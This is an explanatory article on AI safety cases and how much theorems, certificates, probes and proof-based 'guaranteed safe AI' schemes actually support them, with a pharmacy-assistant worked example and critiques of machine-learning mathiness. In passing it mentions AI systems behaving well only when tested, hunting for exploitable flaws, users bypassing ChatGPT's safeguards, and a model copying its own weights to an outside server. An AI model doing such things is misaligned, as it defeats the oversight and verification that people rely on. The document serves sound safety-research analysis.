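# How formal-looking guarantees about model internals should count in AI safety cases

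## Safety cases and formal claims about what happens inside a model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The operator of a British nuclear plant needs one before restarting a reactor, and the regulator's inspectors check it for gaps. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, and the government institutes that test them have been trying to write comparable documents for AI. Some of the evidence on offer is mathematical: a theorem, a numerical bound or an exact definition, applied to what happens inside the network rather than to its outputs. Such a result can be correct and still add nothing to the case for safety. Judging whether it does add something requires some terms from safety engineering and from the study of neural networks' internals.

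### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases grew out of accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice through six British industries. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959. The Act and its 1965 revision introduced licensing and the duty to produce a safety case. The inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform brought the requirement to offshore installations. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham Junction train collision of 1988 changed how railway operators assessed risk, and railway safety case regulations followed in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies.

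Under the older approach, a manufacturer showed safety by meeting the regulator's technical rules. In a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the manufacturer has to argue that the system meets it. This leaves room for new technology, but the regime then depends on the quality of the argument and on having someone competent to challenge it.

Aviation is only a partial precedent for AI safety cases, though papers on the subject often list it as one. European air traffic bodies use safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require one, and aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues also found no empirical evidence that safety case regimes outperform the alternatives. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, which is a sensible reason but a weaker one than a track record.

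### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case starts from a top-level claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives the example that a reactor can safely restart with its graphite in its current condition and run at normal power for a stated number of years. "Safely" and "in its current condition" are too vague to test, so the writer splits the claim into narrower subclaims, and splits those again, until a test report, a calculation or an inspection record can settle each one. These records are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why the subclaims together establish the claim above them and why each record settles its subclaim.

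An early AI example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), has the same structure. It starts from the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and supports it with two subclaims: the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards off, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. Splitting a claim this way raises the confidence needed in each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that for a seven-part fragment of this argument, in which every part has to hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95).

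*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes two further components, objectives and scope. The objective is the level of safety the writer has to demonstrate. In the paper's purely illustrative sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

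A theorem is one more piece of evidence in this scheme. The Office for Nuclear Regulation states in its guide that evidence has no value unless it is properly linked to a claim. It also warns that an elaborate structure of claims can create an illusion of rigour when nobody has challenged it or checked it against the actual plant. This warning applies at least as strongly to proofs, because fewer reviewers can follow them.

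### How AI developers came to use safety cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began researching safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* argued that existing models lacked the abilities needed for the gravest risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of ability were enough to rule those risks out. That argument would not hold for more capable models, and developers would need others. The institute expected a mixture of experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, and failed attempts by well-motivated attackers to break the safety measures. It left open whether formal proofs could ever scale to frontier models. Nonetheless, some of the demand for theorems now comes from work on safety cases. AISI's alignment team sketches a case for a proposed safety method, looks for gaps, and tries to restate them as well-defined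 problems in fields such as theoretical computer science.

Developers began to include safety arguments in their policies at about the same time. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would put a model with dangerous capabilities on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved the model's safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks have been reduced to an appropriate level. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once its models passed a certain threshold in automating AI research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July recommends that all frontier developers make strong arguments for safety, and commits Anthropic to regular Risk Reports.

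In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers mostly write their safety arguments after the model exists, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed the final tests. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI concede the more basic problem that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. When an argument has that many missing pieces, any part that looks proved is bound to attract attention.

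### What there is to measure inside a network

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. Evidence from activations or weights is white-box evidence, as opposed to evidence from the model's outputs.

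A representation is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode information at some layer. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to stand for one concept, so that activations further along the direction indicate more of the concept. Researchers need to justify the claim that a feature stands for that concept.

Researchers have two common ways of finding such things. The first is a probe, a small classifier, often only a weighted sum and a threshold, which they train on labelled examples to read a property off the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing first flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations revealed things like syntax or sentence length. They add that it takes care to decide what follows from the presence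 of information in a network. The second is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, whereas a probe can only look for what somebody has labelled. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where h is the list of activations, b is a constant offset, each d is a dictionary entry and nearly all the a's are zero. People, or other models, then inspect the texts that activate an entry and name it. By mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of weights.

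### Four kinds of formal claim

A formal claim is a statement about a model, expressed as a theorem, bound, certificate or mathematical definition, that is true only under its stated assumptions. Formal claims about a model's internals come in four kinds, which differ considerably in what they leave unproved.

The most direct kind of formal claim is a proved bound on a model's behaviour, derived from its internals. For example, a tiny network might be trained to pick the largest of four numbers. An analyst reads from its weights that larger numbers always receive more attention, by some minimum margin, and uses that margin to prove that the network answers correctly on at least 90% of all possible inputs. Knowing the internals makes the proof short enough to write down.

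A certificate is a computed, checkable bound that holds for every input in a specified set. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and each input entry xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. An entry of z is largest when every xᵢ with a positive weight equals uᵢ and every xᵢ with a negative weight equals lᵢ, and smallest when these choices are reversed. Carrying these limits through each layer gives an upper bound on the final score, such as a probe's score. If that bound is below the alarm threshold, no input within the limits can set off the alarm, including those nobody tested. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the limits.

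Some theorems show that models with identical outputs must have closely related internal representations. Most language models score a possible next token y after a text x by the inner product h(x)·u(y), where h(x) is the final representation and u(y) is a vector belonging to the token, and then convert the scores into probabilities. If two models give identical probabilities for every token after every text, they must also agree on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a fixed token y₀, which equals h(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)). We can choose as many tokens y as h(x) has entries, such that the differences u(y) − u(y₀) are linearly independent, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix L, with the second model's differences in L′. Then L h(x) = L′ h′(x), and so h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x), which means the first model's representation is a fixed linear transformation of the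 second's. This is a result about identifiability, the property that the available evidence fits only one explanation (here, up to a linear change of coordinates). It assumes exact agreement, but no two separately trained models agree exactly on everything, and near agreement needs its own theorem.

In the remaining kind, researchers report that a finding satisfies a formal definition. The usual example is causal abstraction, the claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm. Researchers test this by swapping internal states between runs and checking that outputs change as the algorithm predicts. Suppose a model judges whether a + b exceeds c, and the hypothesis is that some activations hold the sum. On 2 + 3 against 7, the answer is no. If the hypothesis is right, replacing those activations with the ones from a run on 6 + 5 should change the answer to yes, because 11 exceeds 7. The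 definition requires every possible swap to succeed, but researchers try a few thousand and report the share that worked, so their evidence that the network meets the definition is an ordinary sample.

A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. Researchers check for this with a random-network control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it still returns an explanation. A claim or bound that would hold for any system is vacuous, because it rules nothing out. A finding is fragile if it holds where researchers tested it but fails after small changes to the input, data, seed or method.

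### The removal test

A formal claim in a safety case is load-bearing if removing or refuting it would lower justified confidence in the safety conclusion, and decorative otherwise.

The test specifies "justified" confidence because a page of mathematics may raise a reader's confidence without giving any reason for it. The test also concerns a claim's role in the argument rather than its mathematical quality, so a deep and correct theorem may be decorative where a rough measurement is load-bearing. Nuclear safety cases often support one claim with several independent lines of evidence, and removing one may leave plenty. That line is still load-bearing if removing it lowers confidence at all, which makes the test a matter of degree. Safety engineers use the term "defeaters" for specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, and a good defeater often shows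 at once how much the argument depended on a claim.

### From a property of activations to a decision to deploy

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The developer trains a "concealment" probe on transcripts in which the model was told to hide a drug interaction and transcripts in which it disclosed one. The developer then computes a certificate that the probe's score stays below the alarm threshold for every message in a set X (property P). The set contains 40 standard questions, each about any combination of five drugs from a list of 3,000, which makes about 80 quadrillion messages. The computation has no errors. The developer concludes in the safety case that the model does not hide risks from customers and is safe to deploy.

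That conclusion follows from the certificate only if four bridging premises hold. A bridging premise is an assumption, usually unproved, that connects what a theorem proves to what the safety case needs.

X, the set of inputs the certificate covers, has to include the messages people send in real use. Customers misspell drug names, paste in whole discharge letters and describe a tablet by its colour, and the certificate covers none of these messages. For a general-purpose assistant open to anyone, it is hard to see how a developer could specify a suitable X.

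P has to mean what its label suggests. Every transcript of concealment in the training data contained an instruction to conceal, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the concealment. In that case, P is still true of all 80 quadrillion messages but has no bearing on concealment. More mathematics will not fix this, because the proof refers only to weights and a threshold, not to concealment.

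The deployed system has to be the one analysed. Before launch, the chain compresses the model to save money, trains it further on its own leaflets and connects it to a stock database. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for later changes by including a safety margin for expected gains in capability, and they call for a new safety case once those gains use up the margin. A certificate ordinarily has no such margin. It applies to one exact set of weights, so someone has to recompute it after any retraining.

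Finally, P has to make harm unlikely. An assistant that conceals nothing can still get a dose wrong.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and other planners drew up with more than 100 conference participants, uses systems engineers' distinction between verification (did I build the system right?) and validation (did I build the right system?). The certificate provides verification, but it doesn't establish whether low probe scores were worth certifying, which is a question of validation. If a reviewer gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chain has about a 66% chance of holding, even though the proof in the middle of it is certain.

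The removal test gives different results in two versions of this example. In the first, pharmacists have also checked 20,000 of the assistant's answers from a trial in real shops, most customers' messages fall outside X, and nobody has tried the probe on concealment that arose without an instruction. Removing the certificate changes almost nothing, because the pharmacists' check was already supporting the conclusion. In the second, the assistant runs on a kiosk where customers choose a question and five drugs from menus, so X is exactly what they can enter. The developer has frozen the weights, the probe has detected concealment in models that were not instructed to conceal, and another part of the safety case deals with wrong doses. The pharmacists' 20,000 answers are a tiny sample of the 80 quadrillion possible combinations. Without the certificate, the subclaim that no combination leads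 the assistant to hide a risk would rest on that sample alone, and confidence in it ought to fall.

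## The view that safety should rest on proof

The kiosk's certificate was essential because no practical amount of testing could cover 80 quadrillion combinations. Some researchers think testing is also inadequate for every sufficiently capable AI system, and that developers should have to prove such systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how they might do so. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

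### The case for proof

Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it can't show that none is left. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also predict later behaviour only if conditions stay similar. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on similar roads in similar traffic, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. A proof avoids these weaknesses as long as its assumptions hold, because it covers every case.

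*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) predicts that future AI systems will hack at least as well as the best human hackers. A flaw that ordinary use would expose once in a century then becomes an urgent problem, because an AI system may be searching for it. The paper argues that proof would still hold against such a system, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Tegmark said in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that a proof checker can fit into 350 lines of Python. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system that they neither understood nor trusted.

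Under the resulting proposal, programs would carry machine-checkable proofs of their own safety, and graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without such a proof. The idea, called proof-carrying code, goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a network might learn a task, and other software would then extract what it had learned. Tegmark's example in the talk is a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned its method into a Python program, and the researchers proved, in a verification language called Dafny, that the program adds any two numbers correctly. That theorem is about the Python program, so it supports a safety case if the developer deploys that program instead of the network.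 If the network stays in service, someone also has to prove that the two agree on every input.

The argument about adversaries also applies to a proof's assumptions. An attacker who can't break the proof will look for a false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

### World model, specification and verifier

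"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system (Definition 3.1) as one that has a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a result that outsiders can audit.

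Under the definition, the specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A typical guarantee is P_M(violation of S) ≤ δ, where S is the specification, δ is a small number and P_M is the probability the world model assigns. Without a world model, a verifier could only relate inputs to outputs. It could show that an assistant never recommends more than 4 grams of a drug, but not that nobody comes to harm.

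The paper grades verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2, randomly generated from templates at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures; at level 5 it also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever; at level 7 it also uses internal states |
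| 8 | Does the same, and calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They grade the world model and the specification separately. World models range from none, through causal models that experts have audited, to models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything people want. A level 2 specification is written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI system. A developer could pair a level 9 verifier with a level 2 specification, so a reviewer needs all three grades.

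This scheme, the most developed argument for proof in AI safety, relies mostly on theorems about what surrounds the network, and white-box evidence has a small part in it. Internal states help the search at levels 5 and 7, but the authors state that a guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. They also mention extracting an understandable policy from a network and proving things about that policy, but suspect this may be harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well.

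### Can anyone show that the world model is right?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the Perseverance lander fail on its way down to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in the analysis that Dickson cites. AI threats involve people, who are harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modeling a whole body would also require measurements of its starting state that nobody can take.

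Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if no one knows the temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't. If a system is safe in every situation the model allows, it is safe in reality. A proof of safety therefore doesn't require complete simulations or complete measurements. The main objection remains, however, because someone still has to show that the model leaves out nothing that matters, and for a physical or social system the evidence for that is empirical.

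Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a safety guarantee depends on evidence for the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The proof adds no uncertainty to these figures, but the value of ε has to come from other evidence.

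Ammann's better answer is to keep n small. In one design, the verifier checks only that an advanced controller will, a step or two from now, leave the system in a state from which a simpler, more trusted controller can recover. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and switches to the simpler controller when they diverge. This works where a safe fallback exists, as it may for an electrical grid, but a chatbot can't take back advice that somebody has already followed.

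DNA synthesis became the test case for both sides. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library called Hypothesis, said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed to work out automatically which sequences are safe. The list succeeds as engineering, because it makes the specification short and checkable, but the reply is weaker as a defence of the earlier papers. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that design systems would withhold anything not "provably safe for humans", and the 2024 paper gives the example of an agent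 that verifies the risk of any given sequence. With the list, the claim that permitted sequences are harmless becomes a bridging premise that rests on the board's judgement.

### Who can write the specification?

A second criticism is that the specification is the hard part. Dickson asks how anyone would formally define misinformation, when a genuine photograph can mislead people if it appears out of context. The 2024 paper largely concedes the difficulty. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and a measurable stand-in for harm tends to stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). The paper considers requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs off the network, which the paper calls difficult for black-box models.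 Such a proof would depend on the same sort of probe that the pharmacy's developer used.

Ammann replies that engineers can often avoid defining safety in general by specifying which states of a particular system are acceptable, as they do for power plants, and letting everyone inspect the specification. She agrees that this won't work for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Her reply succeeds for those areas. Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but near-future general AI when they explain why guarantees matter. Ammann's answer is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do. That is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but it doesn't give a developer any evidence for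 a general assistant's safety case.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's broadest objection in his talk is that the three-part scheme has taken the problem and "just moved it around a bit". A developer who can't show that an AI system is safe has to show instead that a world model is accurate. He would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He still wants formal verification in the portfolio of methods.

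The published answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and it matters for safety cases because a reviewer can raise a defeater only against a stated premise. But a careful threat model would also list the assumptions, so the answer doesn't show that the proof adds anything further. A proof does add something when the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion is too intricate to check by eye, as with a controller that has millions of possible states. It adds little when that reasoning is easy and the assumptions are doubtful.

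Hatfield-Dodds also remarked in the comments that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The advocates have the better argument here, because their guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor tests whether that model still holds.

Both sides doubt that verifying large models directly is practical. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers don't apply to the actual program. Ammann largely agrees, but says the approach was never meant to provide guarantees about large models' weights. Omohundro thinks direct verification of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, is unlikely to be practical. He would leave the network's computation unrestricted and have a simple gatekeeper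 allow only actions that come with a proof.

### What cheap proof changes

Automated provers were improving fast on collections of known theorems when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one collection in 2020, and a Meta system had proved 82.6% in 2022. Ammann reported in 2025 that success rates on another collection, miniF2F, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year, as language models learned from the feedback of proof-checking software. By 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and the advocates had been right to predict that AI would make proof abundant.

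Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they regarded the last two as the really hard ones. AI systems now do much of the coding and proving, which leaves the specification, the step Tegmark and Omohundro want to reserve for humans. Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help with proving but much less with modelling and specification.

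Mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture states long before anyone can prove it. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives, and experts can compare that statement with the original conjecture. There is no comparable agreed statement of what "this assistant does not harm its users" means, so experts cannot check a formal version of it in the same way.

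In the pharmacy example, if proofs became easy to produce, the developer could recompute the certificate after every retraining. This would establish one of the four bridging premises, that the deployed model is the one analysed. If each premise starts with a 90% chance of being true and the other three stay there, the chance that all four hold would rise from roughly 66% to 73%.

Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't make false claims provable. If a network misbehaves on even one input in the certified set, no certificate for that set exists, and a prover can at most find the bad input. A better prover doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists either. Whether one exists may depend on how well people understand the network, which is the idea behind compact proofs such as the bound for the network that picks the largest of four numbers.

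AI helps verification most where people can already say what they want. It is easy to specify that nobody can log in without valid credentials, but proving it for a whole operating system used to take enormous effort. If a safety case claims that a model can't copy its own weights to an outside server, that claim could depend on a verified access-control system. AI can also help with harder specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it search for cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids, so that people can decide which result they prefer. Ammann warns against automating the world model completely, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could then introduce errors into the standard that everything else has to meet.

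*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets a standard lower than proof for frontier models themselves, although Tegmark, Russell and Bengio all sat on its planning committee. It defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so a good set of tests can count as verification. It places verification within a layered defence, alongside risk assessment and monitoring after deployment, and calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research. Some theorists have since argued that the obstacle to proof is permanent.

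### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

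The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's arguments from the 1930s. Suppose A is a system that judges whether programs always halt. Let G be a program that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always halts, G runs for ever; otherwise G stops at once. That answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that G halts, but A can never give that answer. If developers extend A to handle G, the same construction yields a new program that the extended system cannot handle.

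The theorem is correct, but its definitions are strict. A single unsolved instance disqualifies a system from human-level reasoning, even if it outperforms people on everything else. A can also decline to answer about G, as a cautious verifier should, and a second checker that assumes A is accurate can easily certify G. The result does not rule out proving that a particular system meets a particular specification. The paper extends the argument to judging whether programs enter "harmful" states, but assumes that A itself never enters one. This extension limits A as a judge of other programs and leaves open whether A could be provably harmless.

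The paper's first version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), has the same central argument but uses "safety" for the property now called accuracy and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level reasoning. By the 2025 definition, a system that correctly answered every request for a nerve agent recipe would be safe. Readers who took the first title at face value would have assumed that a system that is never wrong is safe, but the proof doesn't contain that premise.

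In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can judge the safety of every possible program while being always right, always able to decide and reasonably fast. He also argues that no general method can tell in advance whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. The first result rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute for all programs. Advocates of proof don't need such an algorithm, because they propose to build systems that are easy to verify and to block any action that arrives without a proof, even if that blocks some safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita recognises this trade-off, and accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle the safety of one fixed, finite system, though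 perhaps only with an infeasible amount of computation.

His conclusion that a system can't be both general and lastingly certified depends on his definition of "general", which covers only systems that keep changing what they compute through unrestricted self-modification. By that definition, a frontier model with frozen weights is narrow, however capable it is, and the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to it.

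## The view that many machine-learning theorems do not support the claims beside them

The theorems in the two impossibility papers use "safe" and "general" in narrower senses than the ordinary ones. Critics within machine learning have complained about such mismatches since at least the mid-1990s. They say that a paper's prose often claims something its theorem doesn't prove, and that readers trust the claim because of the proof. They rarely say that the theorems are false. If the critics are right, a reviewer of a safety case can't assume that a published theorem supports the claim beside it.

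### Precise answers to a different problem

In a blog post, *Precision is not accuracy*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford wrote that two groups distrust the mathematics in conference papers: practitioners who have given up on it, and experienced theoreticians who know its limits. He wrote that some authors want so badly to prove their algorithm works that they add assumptions until the proof goes through. Reviewers make this worse by preferring precise results, because precision is easy to check. Nobody knows how to state the real learning problem exactly, so authors state a related problem exactly instead. One commenter reported that a conference had rejected a paper with interesting results because its proofs looked too easy.

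Another commenter suggested requiring authors to apply each theorem to the most reasonable concrete setting that satisfies all its assumptions. The reply was that authors would then tailor their theorems to a single setting. Such tailoring is a drawback in a research paper but not in a safety case, because the developer is concerned with only one setting.

Langford's *All Models of Learning have Flaws* lists the strengths and weaknesses of fourteen frameworks for studying learning. Statistical learning theory, the source of most guarantees about accuracy, assumes that examples arrive independently from one unchanging source, and Langford objects that real data don't. He adds that its bounds are often loose, "sometimes to the point of vacuousness". He concludes that theories need to be tested against the phenomena, like any other scientific hypothesis.

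### Mathiness

The best-known critique is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt. They borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols but "leaves ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". Lipton and Steinhardt apply it to papers that blur formal and informal claims. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and apparent technical depth can make a weak argument in the prose seem stronger. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but knew that reviewers favored them.

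One form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which authors insert to lend authority to experimental results even though its conclusion doesn't support the paper's main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little bearing on the algorithm he was proposing. The more famous example is in the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Adam worked very well in experiments on neural networks, but the paper's theorem was about convergence on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam remained one of the most widely used training methods. The theorem was decorative by the removal test, because refuting it took away nothing that users of Adam had been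 relying on.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. One influential paper argued that saddle points, rather than poor local minima, make networks hard to train. It cited a result from statistical physics that in high dimensions all local minima of certain random functions are "likely" to be nearly as good as the best one. Without an exact theorem, a reader can't tell how likely this is, how close the minima are to the best one, or how many dimensions are needed. Other papers cite real theorems that are irrelevant to their claims. For example, authors often justify methods without guarantees by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which doesn't rule out methods with guarantees.

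A theorem can also lose its relevance soon after someone proves it, because practitioners can change whatever it assumes. A single-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, provably can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a second layer solves the problem, and so does supplying the answer as an extra input. The same weakness affects any safety argument based on a proof that a type of model can't perform a dangerous computation. The proof may hold for the model alone but not for the model with a code interpreter attached.

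### What a generalisation bound promises

Lipton and Steinhardt warn that "generalisation" has two meanings. In the technical sense, a model generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples, when both come from the same source. In the everyday sense, it generalises if it also works for new populations and settings. Generalisation bounds are theorems about the first sense, but a safety case usually needs the second.

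Suppose a developer has a judge, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Let R be its true error rate on the source of the data and R̂ its error rate on n labelled examples. If the developer chose the judge before looking at the examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. This reasoning breaks down if the developer trained the judge on the same examples, because training selects whichever judge does well on them, partly by luck. The usual repair is to make the bound hold at once for every judge that training could have selected. Before seeing the data, the analyst divides the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates and gives larger shares to simpler ones. A candidate that takes C bits to describe gets a share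 of roughly 2 to the power −C. The bound for that candidate becomes

R ≤ R̂ + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where the 2 ln C term pays for marking where each description ends. The developer can now use all the examples for training as well, but pays for every bit of the judge's description.

For large networks, the bound is vacuous because the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, and an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. A judge with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write out, so with 300,000 examples the margin is about 13,600 percentage points. Older bounds use other measures of a network's complexity, such as the number of examples it could label in every possible combination, but these measures also grow with the number of weights, and the resulting bounds are usually vacuous too.

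### Why the classical bounds failed

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues, presents work first published in 2017. It shows that sharper mathematics cannot close the gap for bounds that consider only the type of network. The researchers replaced the correct labels in image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels easily, and the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation made no qualitative difference. A network trained this way makes almost no errors on its training data but does no better than chance on new data. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also cover this case, so it can't guarantee good results for a network trained on real labels. A commentary published with the later version, *Why Don't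 Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, credits the paper with raising the question that came to drive deep-learning theory.

A useful bound therefore has to take account of the particular network that training found. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy did this in 2017 with a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a probability distribution over networks and loosens as that distribution moves further from one fixed before training. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they searched for the distribution that made the bound smallest and obtained a non-vacuous result for a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits. The guarantee applied to a stochastic network, which draws fresh weights from the distribution for each prediction and is rarely deployed in practice.

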